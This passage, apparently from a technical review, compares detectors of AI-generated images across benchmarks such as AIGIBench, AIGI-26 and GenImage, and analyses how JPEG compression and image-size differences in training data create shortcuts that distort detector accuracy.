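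| Test images | Gram-Net, GANs | Gram-Net, diffusion | LGrad, GANs | LGrad, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 84.9 | 53.8 | 85.3 | 66.1 |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 80.8 | 50.1 | 53.8 | 51.1 |
| Half width and height | 70.8 | 50.5 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| Blurred | 84.3 | 53.7 | 73.9 | 70.7 |

On unaltered GAN images, the ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues averaged 87.9%, slightly above both methods. LGrad's advantage over it came from the diffusion models, where LGrad scored 66% and the ResNet 53.5%. LGrad's accuracy there is still low, but it is surprising that a method designed for GANs gained most on other generators. The tests may not have used the strongest version of LGrad. Zhong and colleagues describe its gradients as coming from a well-trained image classifier, whereas its best published version used a StyleGAN discriminator.

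JPEG compression at quality 95, which most people would not notice, removed nearly all of LGrad's ability to detect GAN images. Its accuracy on ProGAN, the training generator, fell from 99.8% to 55.7%. Gram-Net stayed at 99.9% on ProGAN and lost only four points across the GANs. LGrad's drop fits the earlier calculation from its own robustness test, which put its accuracy on compressed images near 53%, although that test used much heavier compression.

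PatchCraft, the group's own detector, averaged 89.9%, with 88.2% on GANs and 91.3% on diffusion models. It cuts an image into patches 32 pixels wide and arranges the most textured patches into one mosaic and the least textured into another, which scrambles the scene. High-pass filters then extract the fine variation in each mosaic, and a classifier uses the difference between the two. Like Gram-Net, PatchCraft relies on texture, but it compares busy and smooth regions of the same picture. Its average fell to 72.0% under the same mild JPEG compression, although it was trained on some compressed images.

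### AIGIBench

*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark AIGIBench, reports real and fake accuracy separately for 11 detectors. Each detector trained from scratch, with the settings its developers had published. The 25 test sets fall into five groups:

- six GANs that make images from random numbers;
- seven text-to-image diffusion models, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6;
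- five face-swapping programs;
- five diffusion systems that put a given person or object into new scenes;
- two collections of generated images from social networks and art websites.

The photographs come in equal parts from FFHQ, CelebA-HQ and Open Images, a large collection of everyday scenes. Before testing, the researchers removed generated images that were near-duplicates, unattractive, or obviously fake to a person.

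One round of training used 72,000 ProGAN images from the usual four categories. A second round added fakes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, for 144,000 images in all. The table gives means over the 25 sets, in percent. Li, Cai and colleagues introduced the SAFE detector in *Improving Synthetic Image Detection Towards Generalization*. AIDE combines features from a large pretrained network with measurements of fine detail.

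| Detector | Real, ProGAN only | Fake, ProGAN only | Real, both generators | Fake, both generators | Overall, both generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.6 | 52.7 | 95.7 | 27.9 | 61.9 |
| Gram-Net | 80.6 | 28.1 | 90.5 | 26.6 | 58.6 |
| LGrad | 55.5 | 51.1 | 85.8 | 39.6 | 62.9 |
| NPR | 78.3 | 58.0 | 93.8 | 41.9 | 67.9 |
| CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues | 91.1 | 35.4 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 72.5 |
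| AIDE | 80.6 | 69.0 | 88.1 | 67.0 | 77.6 |
| SAFE | 91.1 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 79.9 |

When trained on ProGAN fakes alone, LGrad flagged 51.1% of the fakes and 44.5% of the photographs, so its flags barely distinguished the two. With the second training set, it flagged far fewer photographs but missed more fakes. Gram-Net was less accurate overall than the ResNet-50 in both rounds. LGrad was less accurate than the ResNet-50 in the first round and one point more accurate in the second.

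SAFE's lead depends heavily on testing it with cropped images. NPR and most of the other detectors received resized images. With resized images, SAFE's overall accuracy fell from 79.9% to 64.9%, below NPR's. Cropping raised NPR's accuracy only from 67.9% to 68.2%, though its average precision rose from 73.9% to 81.9%. The cropping experiment didn't include Gram-Net or LGrad. Adding random rotation, colour changes or masking to NPR's training left its accuracy between 65.3% and 68.7%.

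### Newer GANs

The six GANs in AIGIBench are a direct test of whether these detectors still do the job that their developers built them for. StyleGAN3 dates from 2021, StyleGAN-XL and StyleSwin from 2022, and R3GAN from 2024. Which Face Is Real is a 2019 website that shows StyleGAN faces. This is the fake accuracy, in percent, after training on both generators:

| Fakes from | ResNet-50 | Gram-Net | LGrad | NPR |
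|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 98.1 | 97.2 | 94.1 | 98.9 |
| StyleGAN3 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 52.6 | 63.6 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 25.1 | 56.0 | about 47 | 28.2 |
| StyleSwin | 70.7 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| R3GAN | 2.0 | 6.1 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Which Face Is Real | 3.6 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 7.9 |

The paper prints 74.1% for LGrad on StyleGAN-XL, but LGrad's overall accuracy on that set and its mean over all 25 sets both imply about 47%. The printed figure is probably 47.1% with two digits swapped.

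Every detector in the table recognises ProGAN, but none is dependable on any other GAN. R3GAN is the most striking case because adding Stable Diffusion fakes to the training data caused the problem. When trained on ProGAN fakes alone, Gram-Net caught 64.0% of R3GAN's images, NPR 84.6% and LGrad 81.7%, though LGrad also flagged half of the photographs in that test. With the Stable Diffusion fakes added, these rates fell to the single figures and 23.6% in the table.

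Average precision on R3GAN fell from 77.3% to 52.5% for Gram-Net, from 69.1% to 58.7% for LGrad and from 75.6% to 61.1% for NPR. The detectors also ranked the images worse, then, so a different cut-off wouldn't have recovered the loss. Training on more varied fakes can evidently make a detector worse at finding images from an unseen GAN, though SAFE still caught 91.2% of R3GAN's images after the second round of training.

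### Face swaps and images from social media

The three methods detected almost no swapped faces. Across the five face-swapping programs, Gram-Net's accuracy on fake images was between 0.0% and 0.3%, LGrad's was between 0.5% and 2.5%, and NPR's was always 0.0%. These programs put a generated face into a real photograph, which leaves much of the picture genuine.

That could explain why the detectors missed the fakes, but their scores were worse than chance. Random ranking would give an average precision of about 50% on a balanced test. Gram-Net and LGrad scored between 32% and 38% on all five sets, so they tended to rank genuine photographs as more suspicious than swapped faces. In the test with BlendFace, one of the five programs, LGrad flagged 19.1% of the photographs and 2.4% of the fakes.

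The choice of photographs may be part of the reason. A third of them come from CelebA-HQ, whose images had been processed by neural networks. These "real" images could therefore contain the generation traces that the detector looks for. AIGIBench doesn't report accuracy on real images separately for each photograph collection, so its results don't settle the question.

The two collections from the internet are closest to what a moderator or fact-checker would see. One came from X, Facebook and Reddit, through searches for hashtags such as #aiart and #aigenerated. The other came from the art communities ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib. Gram-Net caught 11.5% of the fakes in the first collection and 6.2% in the second, LGrad 22.2% and 11.4%, NPR 21.9% and 8.2%, and SAFE 16.4% and 8.5%. Only the CLIP detector of Ojha and colleagues caught more than half of the fakes in both collections, but it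 also flagged nearly half of the genuine pictures in the first.

### Compression, noise and resizing

The same paper repeated all 25 tests on altered images. It compressed them as JPEG files at quality 50, added noise with a standard deviation of 4 brightness levels, or halved their size by nearest-neighbour sampling and enlarged them again. Each cell gives fake accuracy, with real accuracy in brackets, in percent after training on both generators:

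| Alteration | ResNet-50 | Gram-Net | LGrad | NPR | CLIP detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 (95.7) | 26.6 (90.5) | 39.6 (85.8) | 41.9 (93.8) | 71.5 (73.3) |
| JPEG | 0.1 (100.0) | 1.2 (99.6) | 7.3 (95.9) | 0.2 (100.0) | 33.0 (91.1) |
| Noise | 4.2 (98.8) | 10.6 (95.4) | 17.5 (91.9) | 6.2 (98.5) | 58.7 (78.3) |
| Halved and enlarged | 26.5 (96.3) | 25.1 (91.2) | 57.2 (86.5) | 34.3 (94.8) | 66.6 (77.0) |

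Compression made the detectors label almost every image real. Gram-Net correctly labelled 99.6% of compressed photographs as real, but it also labelled 98.8% of the compressed fakes as real. Average precision fell to 55.8% for Gram-Net and 54.6% for LGrad, so lowering the cut-off would have recovered little. SAFE, the overall leader, detected none of the compressed fakes. Gram-Net had done well on shrunk and blurred images in GenImage, but it did poorly in this test, where most of the generators were unfamiliar and the compression was probably heavier than its developers had used.

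LGrad improved on the halved and enlarged images, with its fake accuracy rising from 39.6% to 57.2% and its average precision from 66.6% to 80.3%. Its real accuracy also rose slightly, which is odd because shrinking and enlarging a picture resembles what a generator does to its feature maps, so one would expect LGrad to mistake more photographs for fakes. Discarding three pixels in four may have removed fine detail that had been misleading the transformation model, but the benchmark has no experiment that tests this.

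### When one image in a hundred is fake

Suppose a website receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are generated, and LGrad performs as it did on AIGIBench's unaltered images after training on both generators. It catches 39.6% of the 100 fakes, or about 40. It also wrongly flags 14.2% of the 9,900 photographs, or about 1,400. A moderator who opened every flagged picture would find one fake for every 35 genuine ones. The same calculation for other detectors gives:

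| Detector | Fakes caught, of 100 | Photographs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 27 | 940 | 3% |
| LGrad | 40 | 1,400 | 3% |
| NPR | 42 | 610 | 6% |
| SAFE | 63 | 320 | 17% |

If 1% of a website's pictures are fake, a picture flagged by Gram-Net or LGrad has only about a 3% chance of being fake. If the website also compressed the pictures as in the JPEG test, LGrad would catch about 7 fakes and flag about 400 real photographs.

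### Tests against current systems

Some recent evaluations omit Gram-Net and LGrad. In the Counter Turing Test, a contest at a workshop in March 2025, teams had to separate photographs from the output of five text-to-image systems, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) mentions LGrad only as earlier research. The best of ten teams reached a weighted F1 score of 0.833, and the organisers' baseline, a ResNet-50 that receives an image's Fourier spectrum, scored 0.801. F1 combines the share of a detector's flags that are right with the share of targets it finds, and the weighted version averages the scores for real and fake images in proportion to their numbers.

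Those scores are less impressive than they sound, because a program that called every picture fake would score about 0.76 if the photographs and the five generators each supplied a sixth of the images. On the harder task of naming which of the five systems had made an image, the best team's F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, was 0.499.

*Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (September 2026) introduces CuRe, a detector built on a large pretrained vision network, and includes NPR in a wider comparison. CuRe learns to estimate how much of a blended image comes from a photograph and how much from a generated image. A simple classifier is then trained on only the internal features that respond strongly to that share. CuRe and a retrained NPR both learned from photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes, all saved as JPEG files so that the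 detectors couldn't use file format to tell them apart.

CuRe averaged 89.7% balanced accuracy (the mean of accuracy on real and fake images) over ten benchmarks. DDA came second with 84.5%, and NPR averaged 56.8%. One of the ten benchmarks, Chameleon, is a 2025 collection of generated images that people find convincing, taken from art communities. On Chameleon, CuRe scored 93.8%, DDA 82.9% and NPR 54.9%.

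CuRe also did well on GANs, although its training data contained no GAN images. It scored between 92.6% and 96.9% on the six GANs in AIGIBench, including 96.1% on R3GAN, while NPR scored between 44.2% and 75.1% on the same sets. GAN images therefore still carry detectable traces, and the older detectors failed on R3GAN because of what they learned in training.

### AIGI-26

The benchmark *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) includes Gram-Net and LGrad. It contains 126,600 images from 26 text-to-image generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026, such as GPT-Image-2 and Midjourney 7, and as many photographs of similar subjects. Both groups have the same range of sizes, and every file is a JPEG saved with the same settings, so detectors cannot rely on the simplest format differences.

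They first ran each detector with its existing weights. They then retrained it on 5% of the new collection (12,660 images) and tested it on the other 95%. They also tested the retrained versions, without more training, on two further collections from 2026, DailyBench and Treasure-37. All scores are percentages, and the last three columns show overall accuracy.

| Detector | Real, existing weights | Fake, existing weights | Real, retrained | Fake, retrained | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench | Treasure-37 |
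|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram-Net | 92.7 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 81.8 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
| LGrad | 98.9 | 0.9 | 51.4 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| NPR | 98.1 | 5.4 | 71.2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 63.1 | 67.9 |
| ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues | 96.2 | 9.4 | 83.1 | 86.6 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 68.0 |
| AIDE | 99.3 | 0.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 52.3 | 64.1 |
| MAFDNet | – | – | 89.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 69.8 | 68.3 |

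With their existing weights, the detectors classified nearly every image as real. After retraining, Gram-Net detected 81.8% of the fakes but also labeled as fake almost half of the photographs in AIGI-26 and more than 60% of those in DailyBench and Treasure-37.

LGrad's 55.0% was the lowest of the 17 retrained detectors. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-50, a classifier the same size as LGrad's, received the images themselves and reached 84.8%. The two training recipes differ, so the gradient maps may not account for the whole 30-point gap. But LGrad was retrained on the same generators it was tested on, so unfamiliar fakes don't explain its low score. The JPEG encoding may have hurt it, since Zhong and colleagues had found it close to chance at quality 95. AIGI-26 uses quality 100, which compresses less, but stores colour at reduced resolution.

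MAFDNet, the detector Ding and colleagues designed, has the highest accuracy. It has only 1.04 million weights and combines statistics from the image's spectrum with several filtered versions of the image. One version is made by shrinking the image to half size, enlarging it and subtracting the result from the original, which is close to what NPR does. Accuracy fell from 88.5% to 81.3% without this version and to 83.0% without the differences between colour channels, so both neighbouring-pixel and colour traces still help on current generators when combined with other evidence.

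The lead over AIDE is only 1.4 points, and MAFDNet's design may have benefited from choices made on the test images. The published version, with 40 channels in its first stage, scored 88.5%, while versions with 32 and 64 channels scored 88.1% and 84.4%. The lead is also narrow on Treasure-37, where the ResNet-50 from 2019 came within 0.3 points. MAFDNet has not solved the problem of damaged images either. Blurring with a standard deviation of one pixel cut its accuracy from about 88% to 60%, and doubling the blur left it near chance.

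## How file format and image size distort the scores

On AIGIBench, JPEG compression made most detectors label nearly every picture real. Compression removes fine detail, including traces of upsampling. It may also mislead detectors because many training sets pair JPEG-compressed photographs with fakes that were never JPEG-compressed, so a classifier can learn to treat signs of compression as evidence that a picture is real. A format shortcut is a difference in file type, compression or size that a detector can use in this way.

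### What JPEG does to an image

A program that saves a picture as a JPEG file works in five steps:

1. It converts red, green and blue into brightness (Y) and chrominance (Cb and Cr).
2. It usually halves the width and height of the two chrominance channels, so each square of four pixels shares one Cb and one Cr value.
3. It cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values.
4. It rewrites each block, using the discrete cosine transform, as 64 components that range from the block's average to a pattern that alternates at every pixel.
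5. It divides each component by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.

To display the picture, software multiplies the whole numbers by the step sizes and reverses the other operations. Fine patterns get larger step sizes than coarse ones, and a lower quality setting increases almost all the step sizes.

Suppose a block is a checkerboard of the values 98 and 102, a faint version of the pattern a transposed convolution can leave. Its finest component has a strength of about 13. In the most common JPEG software, the step for that component is 10 at quality 95, so 13 ÷ 10 rounds to 1 and a distorted checkerboard remains. At quality 75 the step is 50, so 13 ÷ 50 rounds to 0. The weaker components also round to 0, so every pixel in the block becomes 100.

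JPEG also leaves traces. It rounds each block separately, so small jumps can appear at the block borders, every eight pixels. The software that opens the file also has to double the width and height of the chrominance channels, which is the same kind of upsampling that GANs perform. If it copies each value into a two-by-two square of pixels, only brightness varies within the square, so red, green and blue change by the same amount from pixel to pixel. NPR takes differences within squares of this size, so its three colour maps of such a photograph would be almost identical, provided the squares line up. The pattern is weaker if the software smooths the enlarged chrominance.

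### How a detector learns the file format

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared the files in six collections that researchers use to train or test detectors, including four mentioned earlier. The PNG format stores every pixel exactly.

| Collection | Photographs | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| ProGAN training set of Wang and colleagues | Mostly JPEG originally, then resized to 256 pixels and saved as PNG | PNG, 256 pixels |
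| GenImage | JPEG, many sizes | PNG, four sizes from 128 to 1,024 pixels |
| DiffusionForensics | JPEG, many sizes | PNG, 256 to 1,024 pixels |
| Diffusion set of Ojha and colleagues | JPEG, many sizes | PNG, 256 pixels |

In the ProGAN set, file type no longer distinguishes the photographs from the generated images. But saving a decoded JPEG as a PNG preserves the compression artifacts in its pixels, and resizing may blur those artifacts without removing them.

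Grommelt and colleagues trained ResNet-50 detectors on GenImage as released and then compressed the test images. Accuracy, averaged over all pairs of training and test generators, was 53.9% at quality 95 and 50.6% at quality 80, compared with the 66.9% that Zhu and colleagues had measured without compression. The detectors still labelled photographs correctly but missed most of the fakes.

That result could mean that JPEG had erased the traces of generation. To check, Grommelt and colleagues took uncompressed photographs from FFHQ and ran them through a detector trained on Midjourney fakes. It labelled 80.5% of them real. That share rose to 94.8% after JPEG compression at quality 95 and to 100% at quality 60. Real photographs have no generation traces to erase, so compression, or the loss of detail that comes with it, must have pushed the detector towards the label "real".

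Image size can distort the scores in the same way. A ResNet-50 usually receives images shrunk to 224 pixels. A typical GenImage photograph is about 450 pixels across and shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel fake from GLIDE hardly shrinks at all, so a detector can use the marks of heavy shrinking to identify photographs. Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to their training fakes. The detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did worst on very small photographs, and the one trained on Midjourney images did worse on large photographs.

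### Matching the training images

To remove the compression difference, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs compressed at quality 96, the most common setting in ImageNet, and compressed the same number of fakes at quality 96. Accuracy on test images at quality 95 rose from 53.9% to 67.2%. At quality 60 it rose only from 50.6% to 55.1%, so these detectors still performed poorly on heavily compressed images.

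They then also matched image size. This was practical only for the three generators that make 512-pixel images (Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and Wukong), because most GenImage photographs are between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. The matched training set had equal numbers of real and fake images for each ImageNet category and contained 75,000 images, down from about 320,000. Mean accuracy over all eight test generators still rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for a ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a transformer. Accuracy on Wukong fell by about 7 points for the detectors trained on Stable Diffusion, which suggests that the shared image size had been helping them.

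Matching compression alone had slightly improved accuracy across generators. This surprised Grommelt and colleagues, who had expected the shortcut to help across generators because every part of GenImage contains it. The 11-point gain after matching both compression and size may not come entirely from the training data, since they also cropped images before shrinking them and compressed PNG test files at quality 96. But the detectors trained on the original files were tested with the shortcut available, which should have raised their scores.

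Later groups made each fake from a real photograph, so that the two also show the same scene. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) call their version B-Free in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate each of 51,517 photographs and to make versions with an object replaced, some with the original background restored. This gave them six fakes per photograph. Their classifier is a large pretrained vision network that receives crops at the original resolution.

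In a comparison on ten test sets, the same network had a balanced accuracy of 61.9% when trained on fakes generated from text descriptions of the photographs and 81.4% when trained on regenerated photographs. Adding replaced objects and stronger random alterations to the training images raised balanced accuracy to 96.4%. The text-based version already had an average AUC of 93.5%, so its main fault was a badly placed cut-off between real and fake. B-Free's training data also helped another group's detector, RINE, which reads features from several layers of CLIP. RINE scored 65.0% after training on ProGAN images and 83.2% after training on B-Free's.

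In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found a remaining mismatch in this approach. JPEG has weakened the highest frequencies in most photographs, but a VAE that rebuilds a photograph fills them in again. SAFE, the detector that led AIGIBench, flagged 93% of such copies, but it flagged far fewer after Chen and colleagues deleted a small share of the highest frequencies. They conclude that SAFE relies on the amount of fine detail. The test doesn't rule out that SAFE relies on true generation traces, because upsampling also leaves traces at high frequencies.

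Dual Data Alignment replaces the highest frequencies of a photograph's VAE copy with those of the photograph, then blends the two pictures in random proportions. The test used a version of GenImage in which the fakes, like most of the photographs, are JPEG files of quality 96. Balanced accuracy was 86.2% when the training fakes were plain VAE copies and 95.5% when they were aligned. On the same images, SAFE scored 50.3% and NPR 51.5%.

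### Shortcut or damage

NPR does much better on the original GenImage files. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, measured a balanced accuracy of 94.4% on them, using weights published by NPR's developers. Guillaro and colleagues, who also compressed the fakes, measured 50.7%, close to Chen and colleagues' figure. Compressing the fakes removes the shortcut but also damages the traces, so either effect could explain the fall of more than 40 points.

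Xu and colleagues separated the two by swapping formats. They took 150 real and 150 generated images from each of 24 test collections and made four versions of every image: unprocessed, JPEG, WebP (another format that discards detail), and a simulation of three reposts on social networks. They paired each version of the real images with each version of the fakes, giving 16 pairings. The format gap is the average change in AUC when the real and fake images exchange versions. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

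| Detector | Format gap | Mean AUC, 16 pairings | AUC in worst pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 35.7 | 48.6 | 13.2 |
| AIDE | 13.3 | 69.3 | 57.1 |
| B-Free | 7.6 | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| Dual Data Alignment | 6.9 | 84.1 | 75.7 |
| CuRe | 0.6 | 91.9 | 91.1 |

NPR's AUC of 13.2% means that it rated a real photograph more likely to be fake than a generated image about 87 times in 100. If compression had only erased the traces of generation, the AUC would have fallen towards 50%, so NPR must have been responding to the format. The detectors trained on matched images depend on format much less, though only CuRe, whose training images were all JPEG files, is nearly unaffected by it.

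Guillaro and colleagues report similar evidence from Synthbuster, a test collection that stores both photographs and fakes without compression. NPR's balanced accuracy was 0.6% on DALL-E 3 images and 0.4% on Adobe Firefly images. To score this low, it must have labelled nearly every camera photograph fake and nearly every fake real. NPR scored close to 50% when Chen and colleagues ran it on the same two sets, so the result also depends on how testers prepare the images.

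Whether images are cropped or resized affects how much a detector can use the shortcut. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained network on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 fakes in two ways. With crops at the original resolution, the network detected 1.2% of generated JPEG images. With whole images, resized, it detected 51.9%. SAFE's developers recommend cropping because resizing weakens generation traces, but cropping also preserves JPEG compression marks.

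Removing the shortcut doesn't necessarily make a detector good. When CuRe's developers retrained NPR on JPEG files only, it still did little better than guessing on average. Compression evidently makes the differences between neighbouring pixels, which NPR relies on, much less useful, whatever the training set.

Matching the formats of the two classes can also fail if the matching process treats them differently. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) used 169,751 photographs from online shopping reviews, which a hosting service had saved as WebP, and 16,776 fakes saved as JPEG. Their detector's area under the precision–recall curve (a measure closely related to average precision) was 99.99%. After they saved the test fakes as WebP too, the score fell to 72.5%.

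Kuturin and colleagues retrained the detector with the fakes saved as WebP, and its score on similar test images recovered to 99.8%. But it caught only 24.7% of fakes in their original format, giving them a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. The detector had instead learned the marks left by the conversion to WebP. Shrinking and saving real and generated images with identical settings raised the score on original files by 17.6 points, averaged over repeated training runs. Even so, a third of the images in a sample of 3,000 changed label under at least one of eight ways of saving them.

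Other 2026 audits found a smaller role for shortcuts, at least in detectors that had no chance to learn them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) studied methods that score an image with an existing network and no training on fakes. Saving all 1,500 of its GenImage test images as JPEG at quality 95 changed the overall AUC by at most one point. This had more effect on robustness results, where half of one method's apparent 2.2-point gain under heavy compression disappeared. The choice between resizing and cropping mattered much more. On BigGAN images, one method's AUC was 91.1% with resizing and 52.8% with cropping.

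Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, found that image width alone almost perfectly separates real images from fakes in Chameleon, the collection of convincing fakes on which CuRe scored 93.8%. All 14,863 real images are 500 pixels wide, and only one of the 11,170 fakes is. Pandey built a version without this cue by cropping each fake to the shape of a randomly chosen real image, resizing it to a width of 500 pixels and saving it as JPEG.

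Resizing and saving can damage traces by themselves, so Pandey also made a control version whose fakes went through the same amount of resizing and the same JPEG saving as the size-matched ones but kept their own shape. With false alarms allowed on 5% of photographs, SimLBR, a small classifier on the features of a pretrained network, detected 84.0% of the original fakes, 78.2% of the control fakes and 75.8% of the size-matched ones. Processing therefore accounted for 5.8 of the 8.2 points lost. Across the detectors that Pandey tested, processing lowered detection by 5 to 11 points, while removing the width cue lowered it by at most 4 and raised it slightly for one detector.

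These detectors resize or crop every image to a fixed square, so they have no direct access to its original width. They don't include NPR, Gram-Net or LGrad, and a detector trained on a collection with the same bias could depend on that bias much more. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Format accounts for much of NPR's score on GenImage, but for little of the drop in score that Pandey's detectors showed on Chameleon.

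Pandey also found no neutral way to match image sizes, because the choice of method can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Synthbuster's photographs are over 4,000 pixels wide, and its fakes are much smaller. When Pandey shrank each photograph to the size of its fake, a detector trained only on photographs and their VAE copies caught 84.5% of the fakes, and SimLBR caught 80.3%. When Pandey cropped each photograph to that size instead, the first detector caught 68.2% and SimLBR caught 77.9%.

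### Gram-Net and LGrad on matched images

LGrad was trained on the ProGAN set of Wang and colleagues, in which most of the photographs had been JPEG-compressed and the fakes had not. The two diffusion collections on which it did best, DiffusionForensics and the set of Ojha and colleagues, also pair JPEG photographs with PNG fakes, which may partly explain why it scored much higher on them than on a third collection.

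Among the seven studies above, only that of Guillaro and colleagues includes LGrad. On GenImage with compressed fakes, its balanced accuracy was 39.6%. Grouping the published AUC scores by the size of each generator's images shows an odd pattern:

| Image size (pixels) | Generators | LGrad (%) | NPR (%) | B-Free (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | BigGAN | 18.7 | 56.9 | 94.1 |
| 256 | VQDM, ADM, GLIDE | 23.6 | 47.1 | 95.3 |
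| 512 | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong | 48.9 | 53.3 | 100.0 |
| 1,024 | Midjourney | 50.5 | 42.3 | 99.2 |

LGrad ranked the small fakes as more genuine than the photographs and did no better than chance on the large ones. The most extreme case was ADM, where LGrad had an AUC of 24.6% in this test but an average precision of 100.0% in Ojha and colleagues' set, where the fakes were uncompressed. The photographs differ between the two tests, so this is not a controlled comparison.

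LGrad could produce this pattern if it treats JPEG marks as a sign of a real image. If larger images are shrunk before LGrad computes their gradients, a 450-pixel photograph loses some of its JPEG marks while a compressed 256-pixel fake keeps them, so LGrad would rate the fake as more likely to be real. But the generators with larger images also have different architectures, mostly latent diffusion, and Guillaro and colleagues didn't match the image sizes, so architecture could also explain the pattern.

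LGrad's transformation model could be a second source of the problem. If the photographs used to train its StyleGAN discriminator had been JPEG-compressed, the gradients could respond to compression artifacts even before the classifier is trained.

There is less published evidence on Gram-Net. Its original training photographs came from CelebA-HQ, where a neural network had removed JPEG artifacts, so the detector is less likely to have learned to tell real from fake by compression alone. Image size is a clearer problem, because the fakes were smaller than the real faces in three of the original tests. Later groups trained Gram-Net on GenImage and the ProGAN set, in both of which real and fake images differ in compression.

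None of the seven studies includes Gram-Net. AIGI-26 comes closest to a matched test, since its real and fake images have the same range of sizes and the same JPEG settings. Even after retraining, Gram-Net was far less accurate on AIGI-26 than the ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues. But AIGI-26 contains no GAN images, and Kuturin and colleagues' results show that saving all images with the same final settings doesn't remove the traces of earlier saves.

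A controlled experiment could use FFHQ, because its photographs are uncompressed and StyleGAN models trained on them already exist. Researchers would train Gram-Net and LGrad on three versions of the same real and generated faces: uncompressed, with only the photographs compressed, and with both classes compressed identically. LGrad would also need a discriminator trained on uncompressed photographs. Researchers would then test each detector on real photographs and images from unseen GANs trained on FFHQ, compressing neither class, both classes, only the photographs, or only the fakes.

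A detector that treats JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph would score well when only the photographs are compressed and far below 50% AUC when only the fakes are. If compression only erases the traces a detector uses, its AUC would fall towards 50% whenever the fakes are compressed. Repeating the test with resized images and Pandey's processing-only control would show whether a detector relies on image size or loses its traces when images are resized.
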